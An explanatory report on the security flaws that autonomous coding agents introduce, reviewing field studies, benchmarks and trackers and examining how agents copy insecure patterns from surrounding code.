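# Security flaws written by autonomous coding agents, and how checking can keep pace

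## How agents write code and how that code is checked

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read a code repository, edit files, run commands and submit changes with little human help. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two widely used examples. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the commands the model writes, returns their output to it and limits what the model can access. Earlier code assistants lacked this loop and mostly completed the lines around a programmer's cursor. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent explores the surrounding code by itself, builds what it has written, receives the compiler's errors and checks whether the program behaves as expected.

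A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make software do what it should not. Programmers wrote vulnerabilities long before agents did, so many teams already test and scan finished changes and have a second reader review them before release. Agent-written changes go through the same checks, sometimes with a few extra ones.

### One change, from request to release

Suppose customers of a company's web application want to upload a configuration file instead of typing their settings by hand. A developer writes a few sentences asking an agent for a feature that accepts a zip archive of YAML files (a plain-text format for settings), stores the entries, and reports how many loaded. Writing this description takes minutes, and usually nobody reviews it. It covers what honest customers will upload but not what a hostile one might.

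The agent then reads the repository, looking for other upload features, the YAML library the application already uses, and the existing tests. It writes the new files, runs them, reads the errors and edits again. The only checks at this stage are those the agent chooses to run and those the harness enforces.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) describes, step by step, a run on a very similar task, in which the open-weight model Kimi-K3 built a configuration importer in Java. The run took 27 turns and about 19 minutes. Near the end, the agent found that the importer would report success with zero entries for a corrupt upload, although the specification called for a failure. No existing test covered this case. The agent replaced the code that read the archive, extended its own test and submitted the work once all 33 checks passed.

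The agent next submits a pull request, a proposed change to a code base, for checks and review before anyone merges it. On GitHub, the largest host of source code, some checks run before the agent finishes the request. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026) explains that Copilot, the company's own agent, runs the project's tests and its linter (a program that looks for style problems and simple mistakes). Copilot then runs CodeQL, which searches source code for patterns of known flaws. It also looks up packages in a database of security advisories, searches for passwords and keys left in the code, and requests a review from a second AI tool. If any check finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before requesting human review. In June 2026, GitHub extended the security checks to Claude and Codex agents that work inside GitHub repositories (*Security validation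 for third-party coding agents*, 2026).

These checks have limits that a user can overlook. According to GitHub, the package lookup covers malware and vulnerabilities rated High or Critical on the standard severity scale, so it misses lower-rated vulnerabilities in new packages. A linter often finishes in seconds, but CodeQL can take so long on some projects that GitHub lets administrators turn it off.

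Once the pull request is open, the project's automation builds the software and runs the full set of tests, often with another security scan. This process, called continuous integration, can take minutes or hours, depending on the project. By default, a person must press a button to start it for Copilot's changes (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026), because the automation may have access to secret keys that an agent's change could misuse. This requirement delays the checks, and administrators have been able to remove it since March 2026.

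Then someone reads the change. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes a rule that whoever asks the agent for a pull request cannot also approve it. This rule applies to the agent that GitHub hosts. An agent on a developer's laptop usually submits changes under the developer's own account, in which case only the repository's rules for everybody apply.

The wait for a first human review varies considerably between agents. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied pull requests from five commercial agents in popular public repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. The median wait was between one and four hours for four of the agents and 12.6 hours for Claude Code, whose changes were also much larger than those made by humans (a median of 495 changed lines, compared with 52). These medians exclude many pull requests, because review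 records existed for only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests and 51.2% of Copilot's, the lowest and highest shares among the five agents.

After approval, someone merges the change into the main code base and the team deploys it, making the new version available to customers. Some teams deploy automatically within minutes of a merge, and others wait for a scheduled release. Teams can also revert, or undo, a merge. In Kraishan's sample, they reverted 11.5% of merged human pull requests within 90 days, and between 6.1% and 14.5% of merged agent ones. People revert changes for many reasons, though, and they won't revert one because of a vulnerability that nobody has noticed.

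### The flaw in the importer, and the words for it

Kimi-K3's importer passed all 14 functional tests that the benchmark hid from the agent, but failed all four hidden security tests.

The cause was one line, in which the agent called the YAML library's default parser, `new Yaml().load(text)`, to read the uploaded text. YAML lets a file attach a tag to a value. With this parser, a tag can name a Java class, a type of object the program can create, and the parser then creates an object of that class. Three of the security tests used differently written tags to create a file on the server, and the fourth made the server contact an outside address. All four attacks worked. The same parser reads ordinary settings files correctly, and the specification did not say which parser to use.

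Most of the vocabulary of software security fits onto this one feature.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the import feature |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A flaw that an attacker can use to make software do what it should not | An uploaded file can create other files on the server |
| Weakness class (CWE) | A numbered type of flaw in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue | CWE-502, rebuilding program objects from data that nobody should trust |
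| CVE | The public identifier of one specific disclosed vulnerability | If a published product contains this importer and a researcher discloses the flaw, that flaw can get a CVE number of its own |
| Functional test | A check that software does what was asked on chosen inputs | Upload a valid file with three entries and expect three entries |
| Security test | A check that an attack on the running software fails | Upload a file with a hostile tag and expect no new file on the server |
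| Static analysis | Examining code for flaws without running it | A scanner flags the line that passes uploaded text to the default parser |
| Dynamic testing | Running software and watching how it behaves | A program sends the importer thousands of malformed archives and watches for crashes |
| False positive | A finding that points to no real vulnerability | A scanner flags the same parser where it only reads a file that the developers wrote themselves |
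| Recall | The share of real vulnerabilities that a check finds | The importer has four vulnerabilities and a scanner reports one, so recall is 25% |

In the table, a finding is one report from a scanner or reviewer, true or false, that a person or program must then assess. False findings can far outnumber the true ones. An early version of Kraishan's detector for insecure file paths also matched harmless lines that refer to another source file, which inflated the count for that class of flaw roughly 150-fold.

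Recall is harder to measure than it looks in the table, because it depends on how many real vulnerabilities the code contains. Nobody knows that number outside a benchmark with known flaws.

Even a small feature can have several classes of weakness at once. *DualGauge* (2025), another benchmark, includes a task to write a function that reads a YAML file from a given folder and returns its contents. Its security tests cover three classes. One test uses a file designed to run code through the parser (CWE-502). Another uses a file name that points outside the permitted folder to the server's list of user accounts (CWE-22, path traversal). A third uses a small file with references to itself that expand until they exhaust the machine's memory (CWE-776). Switching to a safe parser would stop the file from running code but would not prevent path traversal.

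A failed security test is stronger evidence than a passed one. Sun and colleagues point out that a failure guarantees that a vulnerability is there, while a pass covers only the attacks that somebody thought to test for, so the share of programs that pass is an upper limit on the share that are secure. A proof-of-concept exploit is an input or script that triggers a vulnerability. Security practitioners value these exploits highly because a working one leaves little doubt that the vulnerability exists.

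### How much code comes from agents

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote in April that 75% of new code at Google was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the autumn before (*Cloud Next '26*, 2026). Sun and colleagues cite this widely repeated number as the share that agents generate, but Pichai's claim was broader, since AI-generated code also includes lines suggested by an editor's autocomplete. Later in the year he called the number "meaningless" because AI by then influenced every piece of code the company touched, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. The 75% is decent evidence that AI-written code is normal at one very large company, but it doesn't show how closely the engineers read the code before approving it.

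The best figures for the profession as a whole come from JetBrains, which makes programming tools and sells its own coding agent. It surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 68% of them used coding agents at work every day and 90% at least once a week. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that agents wrote an average of about 47% of developers' code in full, and that only around 22% of developers relied on agents for more than four fifths of their code. The developers estimated these shares themselves, in broad bands, and the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and manual code add up to 112%, so the figures are only precise enough to show that agents wrote about half of the code.

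GitHub activity offers a way to check agent use without relying on anyone's memory. *Agentic Much?* (2026) looked for traces that agents leave, such as a line naming the agent as co-author of a change, and estimated that between 15.85% and 22.60% of 129,134 projects had adopted a coding agent. Changes made with an agent's help were also larger than purely human ones.

Agents started over 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*, which draws on GitHub's yearly activity report, *Octoverse* (2026). @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese report on the same data, puts the September count at 110 million, about six times the March figure. It also reports that 90% of pull requests with agent involvement merged within two weeks, compared with about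 86% of the others. In February, the rate for pull requests with agent involvement was 83%, lower than for the others.

Automated checking has also grown. Kumari reports in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* that GitHub's automation service, which runs many of these tests and scans, ran 3.26 billion times in September, more than four times the number a year earlier. A company can buy computers to handle the extra runs, but it can't add hours of a reviewer's attention in the same way.

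Research on the security of AI-written code began with autocomplete, a much simpler tool than today's agents. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) had the first version of GitHub Copilot complete 89 programs at points where a careless completion could be vulnerable. About 40% of the 1,689 results were vulnerable. Because the study tested a 2021 tool in deliberately risky situations, this figure should not be read as the flaw rate of present agents.

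Three questions matter for anyone who runs such agents or has to judge their code.

Models built by different companies can write the same flaw. In the benchmark, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 wrote the same parser call as Kimi-K3 and failed the same four tests. A flaw can also recur within a single code base through propagation, where an agent repeats in new code a vulnerability that exists in code it has read.

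Why can working code be exploitable, even when the agent has tested it as diligently as Kimi-K3 tested the importer?

Scanners and AI reviewers produce findings quickly, but checking may still fall behind the writing of code because each finding needs triage, which means deciding whether it is real, whether it matters and who fixes it.

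## Estimating how many flaws agents add

Studies comparing agent-written code with human-written code have found anything from somewhat fewer flaws to almost four times as many. Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure flaws. To compare counts, they must divide them by lines of code, pull requests, applications or months, and the same code can rank differently depending on which they choose.

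### Choosing a measure

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited 200 public web applications written almost entirely by agents. Vibe coding means asking an agent for software in plain language and accepting the code after reading little or none of it. The paper's results by application size show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Lines of code | Applications | Vulnerabilities per application | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines |
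|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 15 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 to 8,000 | 78 | 4.31 | 0.67 |
| 8,000 to 20,000 | 83 | 6.28 | 0.53 |
| Over 20,000 | 24 | 12.38 | 0.22 |

The largest programs have the most flaws per application but the fewest per line. Someone deciding whether to put customer data into one of these applications needs the per-application figure, because an attacker may need only one flaw to get in. Flaws per line are better for comparing how carefully two agents write code, although a large application may have a lower rate because more of its code is page layout and styling, which offer little to attack.

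Flaws per pull request is a useful measure for a reviewer, who approves or rejects whole changes, but it depends heavily on how long the changes are. If flaws occur independently at a rate of λ per line, a change of L lines has at least one flaw with probability 1 − e^(−λL). At half a flaw per 1,000 lines, the chance of at least one flaw is 2.6% for a change of 52 lines (the human median in Kraishan's study) and 22% for a change of 495 lines (the median for Claude Code). An agent's pull requests can therefore be about eight times as likely to contain a flaw as a human's, even when both add flaws at the same rate per line.

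A team can use the number of flaws added per month to estimate how much work is coming and plan staffing. The number is no use for judging an agent, because it rises when there is more code as well as when the code gets worse.

Researchers also differ in what they count as a flaw. Some count lines that match a suspicious pattern, some count scanner findings, and a few count only confirmed vulnerabilities.

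### Two field studies with opposite results

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had installed Entire, an open-source tool that records what the agent did and marks which lines the agent wrote and which the person wrote. The sessions run from January to September 2026 and come from more than 700 public repositories. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

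Researchers ran Semgrep, an open-source static analysis tool, on the repository before and after each commit (a saved set of changes). They counted the new findings in files that the commit had changed. Commits in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the lines added 0.47 findings per 1,000 lines, about 3.8 times the rate of 0.12 for commits in which a person wrote everything.

The ratio was about nine (0.76 against 0.08) in the first release of the data, in April 2026, which covered 205 repositories. It more than halved as the sample grew, so it is too unsteady to plan around, although agent-written commits had the higher rate in both releases. In the April data, agent-written commits also removed findings far more often, at 0.52 per 1,000 lines against 0.04. Agents may have been rewriting or moving old code, which can delete a finding in one place and create it again in another.

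Kraishan found the opposite in older data, which end in July 2025. The study ran static analysis on 8,933 of its 37,623 pull requests, those containing Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. It searched the added lines for text patterns associated with eight weakness classes, such as a password written into the code or an SQL query built by joining pieces of text. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of agent pull requests (about 224 of 7,708) and 4.6% of human ones (about 56 of 1,225). Kraishan calls these matches "smells" because a text pattern cannot show that an attack would work.

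Two classes of flaw account for most of the agents' advantage over humans. Hardcoded credentials appeared in 0.9% of agent pull requests and 2.2% of human ones. Calls that run text as code appeared in 0.2% of agent pull requests and 0.8% of human ones. No class was significantly more common in the pooled agent code than in the human code. The differences between each agent and the humans were negligible when flaws were counted per line.

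The pooled figure combines agents with very different rates. Cursor had a pattern in 1.6% of its pull requests, Codex in 2.5%, and Claude Code in 9.5%, about twice the human share.

### What could reconcile them

Differences between the detectors explain much of the gap between the estimates. One Semgrep rule produced 33% of all the findings that commits introduced in SWE-chat. It flags automation files that refer to somebody else's GitHub Action, a reusable build step, by a version tag. The action's owner, or someone who takes over the owner's account, can later point that tag at different code. This is a real weakness in how a project builds its software, but it is very different from a flaw that lets one customer read another's records. Kraishan's detector could not have found it because it does not check YAML, the format used for automation files.

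Another 13% of the SWE-chat findings came from a rule about joining file paths in JavaScript. Kraishan counted path problems only where the code combined the path inside the call that opens the file. Close to half of the SWE-chat findings therefore belong to types that Kraishan's study mostly could not detect. The obvious next step is to recompute the 3.8 figure without the version-tag rule.

The mix of agents matters about as much. Claude Code supplied most of the sessions in SWE-chat, which had the worse result, but only 241 (3%) of the 7,708 agent pull requests Kraishan analysed. Claude Code also did badly in Kraishan's study, although the overall result there was good. This support is weaker than it looks, because 9.5% of 241 is only about 23 pull requests.

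The amount of code Claude Code wrote can explain most of its poor results in Kraishan's data, where its excess of flaws per line was tiny. Baumann and colleagues had already calculated SWE-chat's ratio per line, so the amount of code cannot explain that ratio in the same way.

The projects also differ. Kraishan's repositories all had more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity), so most probably had maintainers who would question a careless change. A pull request's list of changed lines also reflects corrections the contributor made during review. The SWE-chat commits came from early adopters of a new tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from Entire's own repository. Many of these commits may never have had a second reader. Developers who let an agent write everything may also be the ones who check least, in which case their habits explain some of the difference.

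Kraishan's agents were older, and most evidence suggests that newer models write code that is at least as safe, so age alone should have made the 2026 results better. But people now give agents larger jobs. In SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months.

Neither study assigned tasks at random, so neither ratio shows what would happen if the same developer gave the same task to an agent instead of writing the code by hand. For a new project in which one person accepts whatever Claude Code writes, SWE-chat is probably the closer match. Kraishan's figures fit an established project that reviews its pull requests, though the agents behind them are now more than a year old.

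A team can get a better estimate for its own code by repeating the SWE-chat method. The team records which commits an agent wrote, scans the repository before and after each one with the same rules, and divides the number of new findings by the number of added lines. Someone then has to check a sample of the findings by hand, because a single rule that raises many false alarms can produce most of the new findings.

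### Applications that agents built from scratch

Field studies of commits and pull requests mostly cover changes to existing software. When an agent builds an entire application, it also decides how people log in, who may see what, and where the application stores its secrets.

Deng and colleagues' study is the most careful of this type. They started with 9,041 open-source applications in which Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds web applications from descriptions, had written at least 90% of the commits and at least 90% of the lines. They found that 984 of these were web applications running on the public internet, and audited a random sample of 200 of them.

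Two agents, GitHub Copilot running GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, audited every application twice each, using different security instructions each time. The audits produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates and dropping flaws that the coding agents had not introduced left 2,125 candidates. For each candidate, a validation agent then traced whether an attacker's input could reach the flaw and tried a harmless probe against the live site, which left 1,287. Two of the researchers separately reviewed each of these and kept 1,186.

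Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and the researchers rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities as High or Critical. The audit probably missed few vulnerabilities. Two outside security researchers examined 20 of the applications without seeing the results and found nothing new, and the method found 95.7% of the known flaws in a practice application.

The study has no human comparison group, so the 91% does not show whether agents add more flaws than people do. Small web applications that people write in a hurry and put online without review may be nearly as flawed. Half of the applications in the larger collection went from first to last commit in about eight days or less.

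Two security companies have published similar tests. DryRun Security had agents build applications through a series of pull requests and reported 143 issues, with at least one in 26 of the 30 pull requests. Theori examined 28 agent-built applications. Its tools produced 8,827 raw detections, and 434 remained after Theori removed duplicates and confirmed findings with working exploits.

These reductions suggest that any study reporting raw scanner output may overcount flaws. Theori kept about 5% of its detections, and Deng and colleagues kept about 11%. Many of the discarded reports were duplicates rather than mistakes, because several tools had scanned the same code. But even with duplicates excluded, only 56% of the 2,125 candidates in the academic study passed validation.

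The larger studies agree that many flaws involve access control, the rules about which user may see or change what. In Theori's results, its share of flaws rose from 11% in small builds to 28% in a large one. One large build is weak evidence for a trend, but Deng and colleagues also found access control to be the largest category, accounting for 29% of vulnerabilities and appearing in 64% of applications.

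This type of mistake becomes easier to make as an application grows, because every new address it answers needs its own check. In one of the audited applications, the agent wrote a check for a valid key and applied it to a new group of addresses, but left 11 older ones open. In another, the login code looked up the person's email address and let them in without a password, with a comment to add password verification later. Both applications would still seem to work normally to an honest user.

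Chance also affects these results more than a single percentage shows. Deng and colleagues took 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each application to its state before the flaw, and had an agent running GPT-5.6-Terra redo each task three times. The same or a similar flaw returned in 54 of 210 runs. They also varied the model, the instructions and the harness, for 560 combinations of task and setup. In 22% of these, three runs under identical conditions produced a mixture of safe and unsafe code. A test in which each agent builds each application once, with only 30 pull requests in total, can easily rank two agents in the wrong order.

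DryRun, Theori and Veracode all sell security products, and each gains if buyers think AI-written code is dangerous. Their counts may still be right, and Theori threw out 95% of its detections, which made its result less alarming. SWE-chat comes from Stanford, and Kraishan is at Texas Tech University. The vibe-coding study has one independent author, one at the National University of Singapore, and one at Microsoft, which sells both coding agents and security software.

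### Veracode's pass rates

Veracode's series is the longest-running measurement, and newspapers often quote it. The company gives language models short coding tasks that don't mention security and can be completed safely or unsafely, then reports the share of safe answers. The first edition used 80 tasks and more than 100 models, according to Help Net Security's *AI can write your code* (2025). Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) found that 45% of answers were unsafe, a pass rate of 55%.

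Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported an average of 56% a year later. In October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

The October tests covered four weakness classes. Wysopal, in *Why AI coding is widening the software security gap*, gives the results before that update, which makes a comparison possible. (Chris Wysopal is a co-founder of Veracode.)

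| Weakness class | Before the October update | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (CWE-89), where input changes a database query | 83% | 84% |
| Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | 87% | 87% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-80), where input runs as a script in someone else's browser | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection (CWE-117), where input forges entries in a log file | 12% | 13% |

These numbers do not fit the headline. If the mix of tasks stays the same, an average cannot rise by six points when none of its parts rises by more than three. The results by programming language do not fit it either, since none moved by more than about two points, and Java is still at 31%.

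The headline figure and the breakdowns probably cover different sets of models. Veracode described the 56% as an average over more than 100 models since the programme began, while 62% matches the average of the 18 models on the October list. Qwen 3.7-Max, which was on both the July and October lists, scored 50% each time. The newest models do seem better, since the top score rose from 68% to 73%, but the six-point rise from 56% to 62% is weak evidence that AI-written code in general improved that much between July and October.

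Veracode's narrow choice of four flaw classes matters more for practical use. A model can do very well on SQL injection and cryptography, fail nearly every test of the other two, and still get a middling overall score. None of the four classes covers access control or login, where the audits of complete applications found many of their flaws. Veracode also tested the models alone, without a harness that could run a scanner or let the model correct its own work.

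Veracode wrote every task to offer an unsafe option, so a 62% pass rate doesn't mean that 38% of ordinary changes are vulnerable. The series is most useful for comparing models on those four classes. Controlled benchmarks that test a finished program by attacking it, covered in a later section, better reflect what an agent delivers.

### Tracing disclosed vulnerabilities back to agents

Another approach starts with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public tracker of those that AI coding tools introduced.

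Vibe Security Radar collects security advisories from public databases and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw. It then uses `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, to find where the repaired lines came from. If that earlier commit has traces of any of 40 AI tools, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address, a language model reads the fix to work out what the flaw was. The model then judges whether the earlier commit caused the flaw or only changed the same file.

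For example, the tracker attributes to Claude Code a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant (CVE-2026-22171). An attacker could control an identifier that the code put directly into the path of a temporary file, and could use that identifier to write files outside the temporary folder.

By 24 March 2026 the tracker had attributed 78 vulnerabilities to agents, out of 46,831 advisories. The ratio, about 0.2%, is not a reliable estimate of the share of vulnerabilities that agents cause, because the tracker could trace only the 24% of advisories that came with a fix it could use. The tracker also doesn't cover closed-source software, and many agents leave no trace in a commit, or the developer removes it.

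Confirmed counts can fall far short of the number of flaws agents add. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be heavily vibe-coded, but the team could confidently confirm only around 20. Zhao described the team's overall count as a lower bound.

Missing checks probably also cause undercounting. A repair that only adds a missing permission check changes no old line, so `git blame` can't reliably identify the commit that introduced the flaw. The application audits found that missing checks are common in agent-built software. The language model may also cause a few overcounts by wrongly attributing flaws to agents' commits, but the undercount is almost certainly much larger.

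The monthly count of flaws found in agent-written code rose quickly in early 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports 6 in January, 15 in February and 35 in March. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports about 18 from May to December 2025. More agent-written code or more people searching for flaws would produce this rise even if each line were as safe as before. The count is good evidence that agents' mistakes reach published software and that researchers find them there, but it doesn't measure the rate at which agents add flaws.

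The same signatures distort comparisons between products. Claude Code and Copilot account for most of the cases, which Zhao attributes partly to the clear signatures they leave.

### When the rate falls and the total rises

Even if Kraishan's favourable result holds, a team that adopts agents can end up with more flawed changes. The total is the number of pull requests multiplied by the share that have a flaw. If agents take over all the writing, the total rises when the number of pull requests grows by a factor of more than about 1.59, the ratio of the human share to the agent share (4.6 / 2.9).

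Suppose a team's people used to open 1,000 pull requests in some period and its agents now open 2,090. (The growth factor of 2.09 comes from a study described in the section on whether checking keeps up with writing.) The number of pull requests with a flaw would rise from 46 to about 61, an increase of roughly a third, even though each one is less likely to be flawed.

The choice of agent can matter more than the growth in output, if the shares in Kraishan's sample carry over.

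| Who writes the code | Pull requests | Share with a suspicious pattern | Pull requests with a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 4.6% | 46 |
| All five agents, pooled | 2,090 | 2.9% | 61 |
| Cursor | 2,090 | 1.6% | 33 |
| Codex | 2,090 | 2.5% | 52 |
| Claude Code | 2,090 | 9.5% | 199 |

The last row overstates the problem because Claude Code's pull requests were so long that a team would need fewer of them to do the same work. The figures in every row are counts of suspicious patterns, only some of which will be vulnerabilities.

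With SWE-chat's ratio, the same calculation puts scanner findings at about eight times the old level (3.8 × 2.09), assuming the team's added lines grew by 2.09 times and agents wrote all of them. Estimates based on the two best field studies therefore range from a third more findings to eight times as many for a team that doubles its output, so a team should measure its own code before deciding how much checking to pay for. Under the lower estimate, the team in the example could keep flawed pull requests at the old 46 by reducing the share with flaws to 2.2% or by catching the additional 15 before they merge.

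## Tracing how one flaw spreads to many systems

The estimates so far treat each flaw as independent, but agents can write the same flaw many times. Suppose a company has 40 services, each with a 5% chance of having a particular flaw. On average, two services will have it, whether or not the flaws are independent. If each agent makes the mistake independently, there is almost no chance that more than ten services have it, but if all 40 services come from one template, there is a 5% chance that a single exploit works on every one of them.

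### Three routes to the same flaw

| Route | How the flaw repeats | How it shows itself |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | An agent reads insecure code in the repository and writes new code the same way | The copies are in one repository, one of them is older than the agent's change, and the agent's log shows that it opened the older file first |
| Shared template | One session, or several agents working in parallel, applies the same starter code or instruction file to many services | The copies appear within hours or days of each other, in services with the same owner or platform, and often lack the same check |
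| Shared model | Developers with no connection to each other ask the same model for the same feature | The copies appear in unrelated code bases, with different names and layout but the same unsafe choice |

An instruction file is a text file of rules, such as which library to use, that the harness gives the agent at the start of every session. If a rule in the file required agents to read settings with the YAML library's default parser, every service that accepts uploaded settings could have the same flaw as Kimi-K3's importer.

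The routes can also combine. A model that tends to write a certain flaw may introduce it in a company's first service, the team may turn that service into a template, and later agents may reproduce the flaw from whichever copy they open.

### What agents copy from the code around them

Sun and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, tested imitation directly by giving agents the same task in repositories that differed only in their existing code. In the secure context, existing code that does a similar job handles the danger properly. In the insecure context, that code has vulnerabilities that the new code could also have. The empty context has no similar code. The prompt and security tests also stay the same, so any difference in the results comes from the existing code or from chance.

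One part of the study used 96 tasks that involved writing backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. The tasks covered 24 applications, each in four programming frameworks. The agent had to write a new application in a folder beside up to five finished ones, which it did not need for the job. Two smaller models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, had written the finished applications. The researchers then made a secure and an insecure version of each, covering seven classes of weakness that included SQL injection, path traversal and missing permission checks.

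The other part used 20 pairs of tasks in five open-source C/C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. Each pair started from a known memory-safety flaw, where a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. The researchers removed the code around the flaw and asked the agent to write the missing piece from a short description. Similar code elsewhere in the repository had the necessary check in one task of each pair and lacked it in the other. None of these tasks used an empty context, because the missing code depends on the repository around it.

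Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did both the backend and the C/C++ tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did only the C/C++ tasks. The Claude and GLM models ran in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex. There were three runs of each backend task and five of each C/C++ task.

The main measure is the secure pass rate, the share of runs whose code both works and resists the attacks in the test set. Each run gets a score:

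score = pass × sec₁ × sec₂ × … × secₖ

Here pass is 1 if the code passes its functional tests, and each sec is 1 if the attacks for one weakness class fail. If any of these values is 0, the whole score is 0. The secure pass rate is the average score over all tasks and runs. For the C/C++ tasks, a run scores 1 if the project builds and one known exploit does not crash it, so code with another flaw can still score 1.

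| Comparison of secure pass rates | Backends, average | C/C++ projects, average |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure context against empty | 3.4 points lower | Not measured |
| Secure context against empty | 4.4 points higher | Not measured |
| Secure context against insecure | 7.8 points higher | 35.4 points higher |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest C/C++ gap of the five agents. Its score fell from 91% in the secure context to 42% in the insecure one, while the smallest gap was 25 points. With 20 tasks run five times each, Sol failed 49 more times per 100 runs in the insecure context. Chance is very unlikely to explain that difference, although 20 tasks from five projects are a small sample of C code.

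The backend effect is much less certain. Each agent did 288 runs per context, so the average drop of 3.4 points is about ten runs. Opus 5's drop of 2.1 points is six runs, which could easily be chance. The effect may still be real, because all three agents moved in the same direction in both contexts. When agents were told to follow the existing style, increasing the number of neighbours from one to five also strengthened both the harm and the benefit for every agent.

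Sun and colleagues suggest that the C/C++ gap is larger because the agent must read the surrounding code to do the task. That is probably part of the reason, but the researchers also chose these tasks because the repository contained a close textual match for the missing code, which makes copying easy.

The 35.4-point gap may reflect the benefit of secure neighbouring code as well as the harm from bad code. In the backends, that benefit accounted for more than half of the gap. The C/C++ comparison had no empty context, so we can't tell how much of its gap comes from each.

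Two runs on OpenSC, a set of smart-card tools, show how an agent can copy a flaw from existing code. GPT-5.6 Sol had to write code that adds two bytes to a file path stored in a fixed amount of memory. It searched the repository and found a function for a different card that did nearly the same thing. In the secure context, that function first checked whether the path had room for two more bytes. Sol copied the block with the check, and the exploit failed. In the insecure context, the researchers had removed the check. Sol copied the block without it, and the exploit crashed the program.

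This kind of copying reproduces particular weaknesses but doesn't make the agent careless in general. When the researchers tried neighbours whose flaws could not occur in the new application, the changes were small and went in no consistent direction, even when the prompt told agents to follow the existing style. When the neighbours had only one class of weakness, new flaws mostly appeared in that class. The largest increases were for poorly protected credentials, path traversal and cross-site scripting. A team that finds a copied path traversal flaw should therefore look for more path traversal first.

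### Prompts and self-review

The results above come from prompts that did not mention existing code or security. Sun and colleagues also tried telling agents to follow the repository's structure and style, as many developers do. With this instruction, the C/C++ gaps grew from a range of 25–49 points to 39–55. In the backends, the harmful effect of insecure neighbouring code on GLM-5.3 doubled from 4.5 points to 9.

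Another prompt warned agents to be careful with existing code and not to bring in bugs from it. Every C/C++ gap shrank, but all five agents still did better with the secure context. In the backends, the warning brought Opus 5 back to its score with no neighbours, helped GLM-5.3 somewhat, and made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's losses. Agents also gained less from secure neighbours under the warning than under the instruction to follow the existing style. They seem to have relied less on all the existing code, whether or not it was secure.

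Unlike the warning, a general reminder to follow security best practice also improved the code that agents wrote when there was no neighbouring code. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol passed all of its C/C++ runs in the secure context and 68% in the insecure one. The five agents' C/C++ pass rates were still 11 to 32 points lower in the insecure context than in the secure one with either the warning or the reminder.

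In C/C++ runs where GLM-5.3, Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra had reproduced the target flaw, the researchers asked the agent in the same conversation whether its code contained any bugs. The agents identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of these reviews on average. In a separate copy of each conversation, the researchers asked why the agent had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, the agent said it had followed another part of the code, which had a similar flaw. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the controlled comparison points to the same cause.

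Without such a question, the agents rarely warned about the flaw. Opus 5.5 did so in its final report in 11.8% of its vulnerable C/C++ runs, Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three agents in none. A developer therefore can't treat a final report with no warning as a sign that the code is safe.

The 69.9% recall supports adding a review step. But the researchers asked about code they already knew was vulnerable, so this figure doesn't measure how often the same question would make an agent report a flaw in sound code.

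### Whether copies lead to more copies

Sun and colleagues suggest that the cycle can amplify over time, because each vulnerable change that a team accepts becomes another example for later agents. Their experiments measured only one step of the cycle. To test whether the idea holds over many steps, this report uses its own simple model, based on GPT-5.6 Sol's C/C++ results with no added instructions.

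A site is any place in the code where a particular mistake is possible, and f is the share of existing sites that are insecure. Sol failed 9% of runs when the similar code was secure and 58% when it was insecure. If the failure rate rises linearly with f between those two points, a new site is insecure with probability 0.09 + 0.49f.

The share of insecure sites, f, stops changing when new code is as insecure as old code, which happens when f = 0.09 + 0.49f. This gives f = 0.09 / 0.51, so the share levels off at about 18% rather than climbing towards 100%. An agent that always behaved as it does in secure surroundings would leave 9% of sites insecure, so in this model imitation roughly doubles the long-run share.

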